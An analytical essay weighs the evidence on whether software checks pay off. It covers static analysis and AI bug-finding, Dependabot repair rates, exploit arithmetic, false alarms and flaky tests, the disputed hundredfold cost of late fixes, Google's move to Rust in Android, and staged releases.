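Better rules would help static analysis tools find more defects. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes research by Mehrpour and LaToza, who rewrote problems found in manual code reviews as rules. They concluded that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of all defects. This is an estimate of what the tools could detect if somebody wrote all the rules.

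Language models can find flaws without a rule for each one. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites research by Yu and colleagues in which language models detected more security defects than static analysis tools, though the models still had trouble with accuracy and context. Models have improved greatly since then, and by 2026 they were finding flaws in old code faster than people could fix them.

However, it is hard to say how many of a model's findings are correct. *PROBE* (2026) compares coding agents (language models that work through programming tasks on their own) with human maintainers, using a benchmark of 2,457 bugs that the maintainers had fixed. Its main result is that the agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. Some of the agents' extra findings may be false alarms, and others may be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The researchers estimate that maintainers would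 fix between 5,200 and 9,400 bugs within five to ten years. If an agent listed exactly those bugs today, the benchmark would count only 26% to 47% of its findings as correct.

### Which findings get fixed

A scanner makes software safer only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Most studies of these fixes look at dependency updates, because the tool proposes the fix and the project's public record shows whether developers accepted it.

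*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 used a bot that opened a pull request whenever a new version of a library came out, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when libraries were out of date, and 1,273 used neither. Projects with the bot upgraded their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects with neither, and projects with the badge did so 1.4 times as often.

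The projects chose their own tools, so the bot may not account for the whole difference. Projects with the bot had about twice as many GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, as those with neither, and may have been better maintained anyway. Developers accepted only 32% of the bot's requests. They worried that an upgrade would break their software, and 24% of automated builds did fail when a library's version changed.

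That bot proposed every new version, whether or not it fixed a vulnerability. Developers accept security updates more readily. *Securing Dependencies*, by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, followed 4,195 of Dependabot's security updates in 978 well-maintained JavaScript projects and found that developers merged 57% of them. *Automated Dependency Management*, a separate study of Dependabot, found an acceptance rate of 59.5%.

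The bot updates that Mohayeji and colleagues studied covered 4,978 vulnerabilities. Developers fixed 53% by merging the bot's update and 30% by hand, and left 16% unfixed. About half of the merges happened within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. Each vulnerability had an 18% chance of remaining after a year.

These figures suggest that Dependabot speeds up repairs, though the study had no comparison group of projects without it. Developers may merge the easy updates first, which would make the bot look faster than it is. Repairs by hand were indeed more likely to involve a major new version of the library. But Mohayeji and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of the affected projects took nearly 14 months to deal with a vulnerable library, and a survey in which 69% of developers with such libraries didn't know they had them. An alert helps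 developers who would otherwise not have heard of the problem.

These high repair rates may not apply to static analysis. Dependabot reports confirmed vulnerabilities, which developers can often fix by changing a version number. With static analysis, developers first have to check whether a warning is a false alarm and, if it is real, write the fix.

### How many repairs stop an attack

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A scanner detects 50 of them and the team fixes 30, roughly in line with the C and Dependabot studies. Suppose also that attackers would exploit 1.4% of the flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck for this figure, which is the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

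Without repairs, attackers would exploit 100 × 1.4% = 1.4 flaws on average. If the team chooses the 30 flaws it repairs at random, it prevents 30 × 1.4% = 0.42 exploits on average, or about 71 repairs for each exploit prevented.

The team can do better by first fixing the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. Of the 50 detected flaws, attackers would exploit an average of 0.7. If the team can rank the 50 well enough that the top ten contain 80% of these, fixing only those ten prevents an average of 0.7 × 80% = 0.56 flaws from being exploited, which is more than the 30 random repairs prevented.

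| Repairs | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws prevented | Repairs for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30 | 0.42 | 71 |
| Ten likeliest targets, good ranking | 10 | 0.56 | 18 |
| Thirty likeliest targets, perfect ranking | 30 | 0.70 | 43 |

Even with a perfect ranking, the team can prevent only half of the 1.4 exploited flaws, or 0.7, because the scanner missed the other half. A scanner that detected 90 of the 100 flaws would raise this limit to 1.26. But if the team made only 30 repairs, chosen at random, it would still prevent just 0.42. Better detection helps only if the team also fixes more flaws or chooses them better.

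The example assumes that scanners find the flaws attackers would use at the same rate as other flaws. Attackers can run scanners too, so they may prefer flaws that scanners find easily. In that case, scanning would prevent more incidents than the table suggests. It would prevent fewer if attackers prefer flaws in the logic of a particular application.

The 1.4% is also an uncertain guide for any one team. VulnCheck's figure covers published vulnerabilities, many of them in software that thousands of organisations use, and VulnCheck counts a vulnerability as exploited after one successful attack anywhere. A team that runs the vulnerable software may never be attacked. Flaws in the team's own code may never appear in a public list, and nobody knows how often attackers exploit such flaws.

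Teams often rank flaws by severity, which measures how bad an attack could be rather than how likely it is. Mohayeji and colleagues found that low-severity vulnerabilities were 2.3 times as likely as critical ones to remain after a year. But Alfadel and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier version of the bot in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* and found that severity made little difference to how quickly developers merged its updates.

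Teams that prioritize flaws by severity alone can still face a long list. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's October 2026 security fixes included 1,415 advisories. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 by the time of the release. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that teams also consider whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed to them, and what an attack would do to the business.

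### More discoveries in 2026

AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to detect. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

Exploitation has also risen, but estimates of how much depend on who is counting.

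| Source of the count | Recorded vulnerabilities | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than doubled | Share steady at about 1.4%, so the number also more than doubled |
| Talos, using the US government's list | Up 105% in a year | Additions to the list up 37% |
| Google | From 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

The Google figures come from *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). By these figures, the monthly number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google also counts a much smaller share as exploited than VulnCheck does. More than 20,000 new vulnerabilities were disclosed in July and August alone, so the 141 exploited in eight months are less than 0.7% of the total. If the true share were 0.7%, every figure for exploited flaws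 prevented in the worked example would halve.

All three counts show more exploited vulnerabilities than before, so the additional discoveries aren't all harmless flaws. That doesn't mean AI-assisted scanning caused the attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping those who look for vulnerabilities more than those who exploit them. The 1% figure may rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest discoveries.

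Publishing a fix can help attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) links AI to faster discovery and exploitation of flaws. According to Greig, the group's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. A team that installs the update within a day is safer, but one that takes a year may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

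Maintainers have not fixed flaws as quickly as AI models have found them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, compared with 60% for the team in the example. Some of the reports may have been recent, so the rate could improve. But if maintainers can make only a fixed number of repairs, thousands of additional reports won't prevent more attacks unless they help maintainers better choose which flaws to fix.

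### Do projects with good security practices have fewer vulnerabilities?

Researchers can also skip the individual steps and compare the results of projects with different security practices. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool, makes this possible on a large scale. It scores open-source projects from 0 to 10 on each of 18 measures, such as whether a colleague reviews each change, and combines these into an overall score.

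*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages of reusable code. Packages with higher scores had more vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more for each extra point. The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

This doesn't show that good practices make software less secure. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and the researchers suggest that people test and attack popular packages more. They also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so any packages that good practices had kept free of vulnerabilities would be missing from the data. The researchers did not score static analysis, so the study provides no evidence about its effect.

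Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, fixed several of these problems. They studied 146,951 JavaScript packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities, and counted unfixed vulnerabilities in each project and its libraries. They then matched packages with above-average scores to lower-scoring packages of similar age, size, popularity, number of libraries and developer activity. They estimate that a high score reduces the number of unfixed vulnerabilities by about 1.9, compared with an overall average of 16.4.

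However, this result partly follows from how the overall score is calculated. One of its 18 measures is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, so a project with fewer of them scores higher even if its other practices are no better.

The results for individual practices avoid that problem. The five practices that best predicted the number of vulnerabilities were code review, active maintenance, protecting the main version of the code, having a licence, and specifying exact library versions. Static analysis was not among the top five for any of the outcomes studied. Having a licence is unlikely to prevent vulnerabilities, so its place on the list suggests that these practices are partly signs of a well-run project. After matching, packages with more code review had more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find them.

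The study also offers some evidence that good practices don't speed up repair. In the matched comparison, high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable libraries, although a simpler analysis suggested the opposite. The researchers suggest that security practices may create extra work for small, old projects with few contributors. They measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't tell whether the practices came before the results.

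### From vulnerabilities to break-ins

None of these studies of scanners, updates and practices measures break-ins. Zahan and Williams explain that researchers usually count vulnerabilities because the data are easy to get. Measuring attacks and their consequences would require up-to-date information about attackers and a complicated assessment of the damage. Because of the same difficulty, the 2019 DevOps survey measured how confident respondents felt instead.

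Reducing vulnerabilities may not reduce break-ins by the same proportion. Suppose a system has three flaws and the team has an independent 30% chance of fixing each, so it fixes 30% of them on average. If any one flaw would let an attacker in, the team must fix all three to keep a determined attacker out, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the attacker instead needs to exploit all three in sequence, fixing any one stops the attack, and the chance of fixing at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%.

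The harm from a break-in also varies widely. In 2017, attackers used a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a library for building websites, to break into the credit-reporting company Equifax and reach sensitive information on 143 million people. Preventing one incident of that size could justify many dependency scans that prevented nothing, but a study of a few hundred firms over one year would probably not include such an incident.

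Measuring the effect of scanning on even ordinary break-ins would require a very large trial. Suppose 2% of firms suffer a break-in through a software flaw each year, and scanning reduces this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to spend a year following about 10,800 firms with the scanner and as many without it.

A more practical study could take vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and check, for each one, how many projects with and without dependency scanning were still using the vulnerable version when the attacks began. If a company switched on the scanner for its projects in random order, the difference between the two groups would show how much scanning reduces exposure to real attacks. The study wouldn't cover flaws in the company's own code or show how many of the exposed projects an attacker would have entered.

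## What a check costs the people who work with it

Even a scanner that reliably prevented break-ins would take up developers' time and add to the computing bill. Companies have measured that time and expense much better than they have measured the break-ins.

### Waiting and computing

An automated check often takes only a few minutes. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports a median of 2.2 minutes and a mean of 9.9 minutes for workflows on its service, so a minority of long runs must account for much of the waiting.

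At Google, developers could wait much longer, because testing every change separately would have taken too much computing. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that ran 800,000 builds and 150 million tests on an average day. The computing needed grew with the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, so it would quadruple if both doubled. Google therefore tested changes in batches, about every 45 minutes at busy times. Developers had to wait for at least one batch to learn about a failure, and the researchers saw delays of up to nine hours.

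The researchers followed about 5.5 million test targets, each containing one or more tests, for a month in 2016. Only 1.23% of the targets detected a fault that a developer had introduced or repaired. The others may still have been useful, since a test that passes all month may catch a serious fault the next year, but Google was paying to run all the targets equally often. In slides about the same work, Google reported that 96% of changes did not alter any test result. It could have skipped testing for those changes, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

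### Interrupted work

A developer who gets a result nine hours later has usually moved on to something else. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the company's static analysis tool, Infer, at first ran overnight on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the tool's findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When the team instead ran the same analysis on each new change and posted the results during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the findings.

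Facebook's developers gave two explanations. To deal with a finding from the overnight list, they had to put aside their current task and remember how other code worked, whereas during review they were already thinking about the relevant code. The overnight findings also often reached the wrong person, because the code's author had changed jobs or left the company.

The timing may not explain the whole difference. The overnight list included long-standing faults that had caused no obvious trouble, while the review comments normally covered only new ones. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* provides some evidence that this matters. Google's developers considered 74% of the problems that stopped their code from compiling to be real, but only 21% of those found in code the company had already accepted. Testing and review had probably removed the worst faults from the older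 code.

Results have to arrive quickly to be useful during review. The Infer team aims for an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change and works to bring the time back down whenever it rises. Analysing a whole program can take more than an hour. Facebook avoids most of that wait by analysing only what a change affects, but it needed specialists to build a tool that does this.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

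Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month, and 1% of them, or 100, are flawed. It adds a check that catches half of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The check raises 50 correct alarms and 9,900 × 5% = 495 false ones. If people spend 15 minutes on each of these 545 alarms, triage takes about 136 hours a month. Only 9% of the alarms are real, because there are 99 sound changes for every flawed one.

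With these numbers, the monthly triage time in hours is

0.25 × 10,000 × (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × false-alarm rate) = 12.5 + 2,475 × false-alarm rate

Triaging the real flaws takes only 12.5 hours, and each percentage point of false alarms adds nearly 25 hours. If the check caught every flaw instead of half, triage would take another 12.5 hours.

| Sound changes wrongly flagged | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Triage per month | Triage per real flaw |
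|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 83% | 15 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1% | 149 | 34% | 37 hours | 45 minutes |
| 5% | 545 | 9% | 136 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 10% | 1,040 | 5% | 260 hours | 5.2 hours |

The 15 minutes is a guess, and the right figure depends on the check. A developer can dismiss a warning about spacing in seconds, but may need half a day to work out whether an attacker could reach a particular line of code.

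If the check is a gate, it also holds up 495 sound changes a month. Suppose each takes two hours to clear, mostly because the developer has to wait for someone with the authority to override the gate. Averaged over all 10,000 changes, the delay is only about six minutes per change, so it would barely affect the company's average lead time.

### How many false alarms developers put up with

According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, no more than 10% of the warnings a check produces during code review at Google may be unhelpful. A check that stops code from compiling may produce no unhelpful warnings. Google counts a warning as unhelpful if the developer does nothing about it, even if the warning was correct. The lead author first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to suit developers, and other companies use a similar one.

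This limit is much stricter than it may seem. In the example, the check wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, and 91% of its alarms are false. To stay within Google's limit, it could raise only about five false alarms alongside its 50 real ones, which means wrongly flagging only about one sound change in 2,000.

In January 2018, Google's system analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on its warnings more than 5,000 times a day, and developers or reviewers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times. About 5% of the clicks were therefore negative, but the real share of unhelpful warnings is probably higher, because some people ignore a warning without clicking. If negative clicks for an analysis tool exceed a set limit, Google switches the tool off until its authors improve it.

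A strict limit on false alarms also restricts what a company can look for. Google mostly used simple checks in 2018, partly because making more sophisticated ones accurate enough would have taken a lot of work. Facebook accepts more false alarms for flaws that threaten security or privacy, because missing such a flaw could do more harm. It sends some of these findings to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to raise them with the developer. This spares developers some false alarms, but the engineer still has to read them.

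Developers may stop using a check that raises too many false alarms. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought static analysis was beneficial, but false alarms and the way the tools presented warnings discouraged them from using it. Speakers in the webinars that Rajapakse and colleagues analysed said that engineers who see many false alarms assume the remaining warnings are wrong and ignore them. Running several tools makes this worse, because people become numb to so many alerts.

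Developers may also leave accurate warnings unfixed. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the rest were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

When developers ignore alarms, the check takes less of their time but doesn't become more efficient. If they triage a random third of the 545 alarms, they spend 45 hours instead of 136 but find only about 17 of the 50 flaws, so each flaw still takes 2.7 hours to find. The company pays as much as before for computing and upkeep.

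### Tests that fail for no reason

Automated tests can also raise false alarms. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because a server responded slowly. Google reported on its testing blog that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that it was introducing flaky tests about as fast as it fixed them. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test, so a Google developer who saw a new failure had good reason to suspect the test before the code.

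How common flaky tests seem depends on how researchers count them. In the month that Memon and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of all test targets were flaky, but flaky targets made up about 40% of those that both passed and failed that month.

Even very rare false failures add up when a change must pass many tests. If a change triggers 1,000 tests, and each fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Teams often rerun a failed test and accept the change if the test passes. The rerun uses more computing and may hide a real fault. One developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) had treated a test as flaky when a real fault in the product was making it fail intermittently.

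Seven of the people interviewed for that study said flaky tests disrupted continuous integration. On one project, tests mishandled dates and failed at the start of every month, so for about five days a developer there couldn't tell whether new work had broken anything. Another participant feared that in the worst case developers would write fewer tests to avoid the trouble, and more faults would go undetected.

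Flaky tests can take a lot of time to repair. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites a company whose developers spent 1.28% of their time on such repairs, which cost $2,250 a month. That is about half an hour in a 40-hour week, and it excludes time spent investigating false failures without repairing the test. A single repair can take much longer. *FlakyGuard* (2025) reports a survey of 19 developers about a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically. Eight of them estimated that it saved at least a day per test, although they had not done the same repairs by hand to compare.

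Teams may save much of this time by looking for shared causes. Parry and colleagues examined 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. One repair, such as replacing an unreliable server, might therefore fix a dozen tests.

### Upkeep

Checks also need maintenance. Before Google lets a new check block code from compiling, its engineers search the entire codebase for existing violations and prepare a fix for each. The team that owns the code then has to review the fix. In a survey described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, 57% of developers who received these fixes were happy to get them, 41% were neutral, and 2% complained of busywork.

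Even accurate checks can cause complaints. One of Google's checks warned developers when they gave a function too many values, and about once a week someone reported that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the developers had misunderstood which codes the function accepted. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message. This work is practical for Google because a few people can improve a message for thousands of developers. On a team of five, the same effort would help with far fewer changes.

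### More changes to check

AI adds to this burden by increasing the number of changes. If the company in the example makes 59% more changes, matching the growth in average throughput on CircleCI's service, the same check raises 867 alarms a month instead of 545. Triage takes 217 hours a month, even if AI-written code is no worse than the old code and the check is just as accurate.

CircleCI also found that more builds were failing. In September 2025, 70.8% of workflows on the main version of the code succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. Across all versions, the median time from a failed build to a successful one rose 13%, to 72 minutes. The median team did 15% more work on separate copies of the code, where developers try out changes, but ran 7% fewer workflows on the main version. CircleCI concludes that most teams are struggling to review and integrate what AI helps them write.

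CircleCI estimates that a team making five changes a day to the main version would lose about 250 hours a year if its success rate fell from 90% to 70%. The drop would cause one more failure a day, and the estimate assumes each takes an hour. For a team making 500 changes a day, the loss would be equivalent to 12 full-time engineers.

This estimate probably overstates how much time the checks take from developers. The hour is the time until the build works again, and developers can do other things in the meantime. When a build fails because of a real fault, someone would have had to repair it anyway, perhaps after it had reached users. The check itself adds only the time spent on false failures and the time other developers lose while the build is broken. CircleCI doesn't separate real failures from false ones, and it sells a product meant to reduce both.

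Human review has become a bottleneck too. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a survey by JetBrains, which makes developer tools. Teams that use AI said the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. This fits the much longer review times that Faros measured.

AI can also do some of the work of checking. In the JetBrains survey, 48.8% of organisations used it for at least one pipeline task, such as diagnosing a failed build or repairing a test. Only 8% ran AI as a step in a build or test. Teams that used AI complained of unpredictable bills, so they may be replacing some of the time spent on triage with spending on computing.

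### The hundredfold saving

Advocates of early checks usually argue that the checks pay for themselves because faults are much cheaper to fix early. In 2019, Puppet, CircleCI and Splunk repeated the best-known figures for this and attributed them to a study by an IBM institute. They wrote that a fault found during coding costs six times as much to fix as one found during design, a fault found in testing 15 times as much, and a fault found in production 100 times as much.

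Nobody seems to be able to find the study behind these figures. *Rubric*, a set of research notes on the claim, traces them to a software engineering textbook by Pressman, which cites IBM course notes from 1981. The institute that produced the course notes was an internal training programme, and it is unclear whether the figures came from real projects. If they did, the data are from 1981 or earlier.

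Other old studies did measure real projects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) identified nine sources that claimed to use project data. Several reported steep increases in cost, but Menzies and his colleagues could no longer obtain their data. Others found much smaller increases. At one NASA centre, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

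Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers recorded the stage at which each fault arose, the stage at which they removed it, and the time they spent. The researchers divided the time spent on each task by the number of faults removed. The median times for faults that arose during coding were as follows.

| Stage at which developers removed the fault | Median time per fault |
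|---|---|
| Author's own review of the code | 10 minutes |
| Inspection by colleagues | 10 minutes |
| Testing of individual parts | 12 minutes |
| Testing of the parts together | 14 minutes |
| Testing of the whole system | 13 minutes |
| Testing with users | 16 minutes |

The time to fix faults in the requirements, which describe what the software should do, increased more, from 13 minutes in the first review to 24 minutes when the whole system was tested. The slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. But the times varied so much from fault to fault that neither increase was statistically distinguishable from chance. The only increase that could be distinguished from chance was for faults from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix if they lasted until individual parts were tested.

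The study doesn't show that late repair is always easy. Its data stop before the software went into use, so they don't cover repairs in production, where the supposed hundredfold increase occurs. The researchers reply that earlier studies reported large increases even before release, whereas their own study found none. Their projects were also mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all used the Team Software Process, a method with careful planning and frequent reviews. Such a method might remove the worst faults early and leave easier ones for later. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it.

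Some kinds of fault probably do become much more expensive to fix. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter article on this research, tentatively reaches that conclusion, citing an analysis in which the faults that took six days or more to fix included features that interfered with one another and poor overall system performance. These are mostly design problems, and tests or static analysis run on a finished change come too late to prevent them.

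### When a check repays its cost

Even if the IBM figures were right, they would not justify multiplying the savings from a pipeline check by 100. The factor of 100 compares production with design, but a pipeline check runs after a developer has written the code. On the same figures, a fault found in production costs about 17 times as much to fix (100 ÷ 6) as one found during coding. If the early repair takes 10 minutes, the late one takes 167, so the check saves about 2.6 hours.

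The next table shows the net hours per month added by the check that catches 50 flaws a month, under three possible time savings. The figures count only triage and repairs, and a negative number means the check saves time.

| Saving for each flaw caught | 5% of sound changes wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (the rise from author's review to user testing in Menzies and colleagues' data) | 131 | 32 | 10 |
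| 2.6 hours (17-fold increase) | 6 | −93 | −116 |
| 16.5 hours (100-fold increase) | −689 | −788 | −810 |

With the saving from Menzies and colleagues' data, the check loses time at all three false-alarm rates. With the 17-fold increase, it roughly breaks even at a 5% false-alarm rate and saves a lot of time at 1%. Only the hundredfold increase makes false alarms almost irrelevant, so a manager who believes that figure could approve almost any check, however many false alarms it raises.

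The true saving depends partly on how easily the company can correct its software after release. Facebook can repair its website several times a day, but it releases new versions of its mobile apps weekly, and some users don't install them. A check that catches crashes is therefore likely to save more on an app than on the website, even if the repair takes the developer just as long.

The table also assumes that developers fix all 50 flaws. If they fix 70%, roughly the share at Facebook when findings appeared during review, each repair has to save 3.9 hours instead of 2.7 to offset 136 hours of triage. If they fix none, as almost happened with the overnight list, the check saves no time to offset the triage.

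The time a check saves also depends on whether something else would have caught the flaws. Suppose later tests would have found 40 of the 50 before release, so that catching them earlier saves only six minutes each, or four hours in total. For the check to save as much time as it takes, each of the other ten must save about 13 hours at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only about one hour at 0.1%.

The savings on repairs alone can justify a check if it raises few false alarms, developers act on its findings, and it catches flaws that would otherwise reach users. Those savings must also outweigh the waiting, computing and upkeep it requires, which are small for a simple rule that runs in seconds and large for a test suite like Google's. A check that raises many false alarms usually has to prevent serious harm to be worthwhile, as some security checks may well do.

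## Controls that came closest to costing nothing

A control that stops developers from making a kind of error leaves nothing to triage. The best-documented case is Google's use of the programming language Rust in Android, its phone operating system. Other controls limit how many people are affected by the errors that get through. These include staged releases, automatic reversal and feature switches, which turn part of a program on or off without a new release.

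### Errors the compiler rejects

In C and C++, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, or use memory it has already released. If it reserves room for 20 values and reads a 21st, it gets whatever happens to be there. Attackers can often use such errors to steal data or take over a machine. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make these errors before the program can run, and checks while it runs catch others, such as reading the 21st value. Developers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Android's Rust code.

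Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, around 2019. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

Memory vulnerabilities fell in number as well as share. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that total vulnerabilities roughly halved, from about 290 to 150, while those of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Rust does little about many of those other kinds. For example, it would not stop the online shop from showing order 1001 to the wrong customer.

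Google achieved this without rewriting its old code, which runs to tens of millions of lines. In 2021 it found that about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so the density of flaws falls roughly as

density after t years = starting density × e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code has e², or about 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes found in a study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4. If developers stop adding memory errors, the old ones therefore dwindle, but only because people keep maintaining the old code. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, so Rust and the other safe languages don't deserve all the credit.

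The difference between the languages is still very large. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in C and C++. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and the usual statistical formula for rare events puts the true rate as high as 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than in C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if they had found only one in ten, the rate would be 2 per million, or 500 times lower.

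Google caught the Rust flaw before public release. An older defence, which places inaccessible memory around some blocks of memory, had already made the flaw cause a visible crash and would have kept attackers from exploiting it. Google therefore still runs its older protections alongside Rust.

### Was the work comparable?

Vander Stoep also compares delivery in Rust and C++, using measures based on DORA's. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep concludes that the safer option is now also faster.

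This comparison is better than those in most surveys because the figures come from one company's records. Vander Stoep groups changes by size, includes only Google's own Android developers, and notes that many of them write in both languages. By 2025 there was also slightly more new Rust code than new C++ code, so the results don't come from a few small experiments.

But nobody assigned changes to Rust or C++ at random. A new component is a natural place to use Rust, while a C++ change may have to fit into 15-year-old code that few people understand. Two 200-line changes can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and the C++ change might have caused more trouble in any language. The overlap between Rust and C++ developers helps less than it seems to, because Vander Stoep doesn't report results for the same person working in both languages. A stronger study would compare each developer's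 Rust and C++ changes to components of similar age and purpose.

The measures are also incomplete. Review is only one part of lead time, and a reversal rate misses faults that developers fix with a further change, which DORA's change fail rate would include if the fix was urgent. Even so, a difference in difficulty would have to be large to explain a fourfold gap in reversals. Rust probably does prevent some reversals, since its compiler also catches errors unrelated to memory, such as a case the developer forgot to handle.

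### Who paid for Rust

Developers had to wait years for these benefits. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) describes 18 months of work to add support for the language, which only a few early projects were using at the time. Engineers had to maintain new compilers and libraries, adapt the testing systems and train developers. Google expected that extending Rust to more of the operating system would take several more years.

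Google's *Rust fact vs. fiction* (2023) draws on a survey of the company's developers who wrote Rust in 2022. Within two months, about two thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code, but only a third were as productive as in their other languages. After four months, just over half were that productive. Google found no sign of a lasting loss of productivity. It said the respondents included more excited early adopters than it would like, so other developers may find Rust harder.

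Suppose learning Rust takes a developer a month of work, and shorter reviews and fewer reversals then save 3% of working time. The developer would need about 33 months to make up that month. A company whose developers usually leave after two years would not recover the time, though it might still think the extra security worth it.

Rust also keeps developers waiting, because its compiler runs its checks on every build. Slow builds were by far the most common complaint in the survey, and only a little more than 40% of respondents found the speed acceptable.

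Google also paid an outside training firm, wrote its own course, and built tools that let Rust and C++ code work together. It gave $1 million to the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, and funded the first phase of the foundation's work on combining Rust with other languages. Other companies can use the results without paying for them. None of Google's reports gives the total cost, so we can't calculate the net cost.

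Rust can also remove the need for a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges in which Google often runs risky C++ code. Sandboxes take up memory and slow programs down. Google reports that a Rust tool for making QR codes in Chromium, the project behind its Chrome browser, ran 20 times faster after developers removed its sandbox. For new code at a company that has already trained its developers, Rust may well save more than it costs.

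### How a staged release decides to continue

Prevention works only for errors that someone anticipated, but a staged release can limit the harm from unexpected errors, as long as they affect something the company measures.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains how this works at the company, whose network carries traffic for many websites. The team responsible for a piece of software decides in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how quickly to widen the release, and what to do if it fails. A new version first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of some free customers, and then a growing share of all customers. If a measurement goes outside its limits at any stage, the system restores the old version without waiting for a person.

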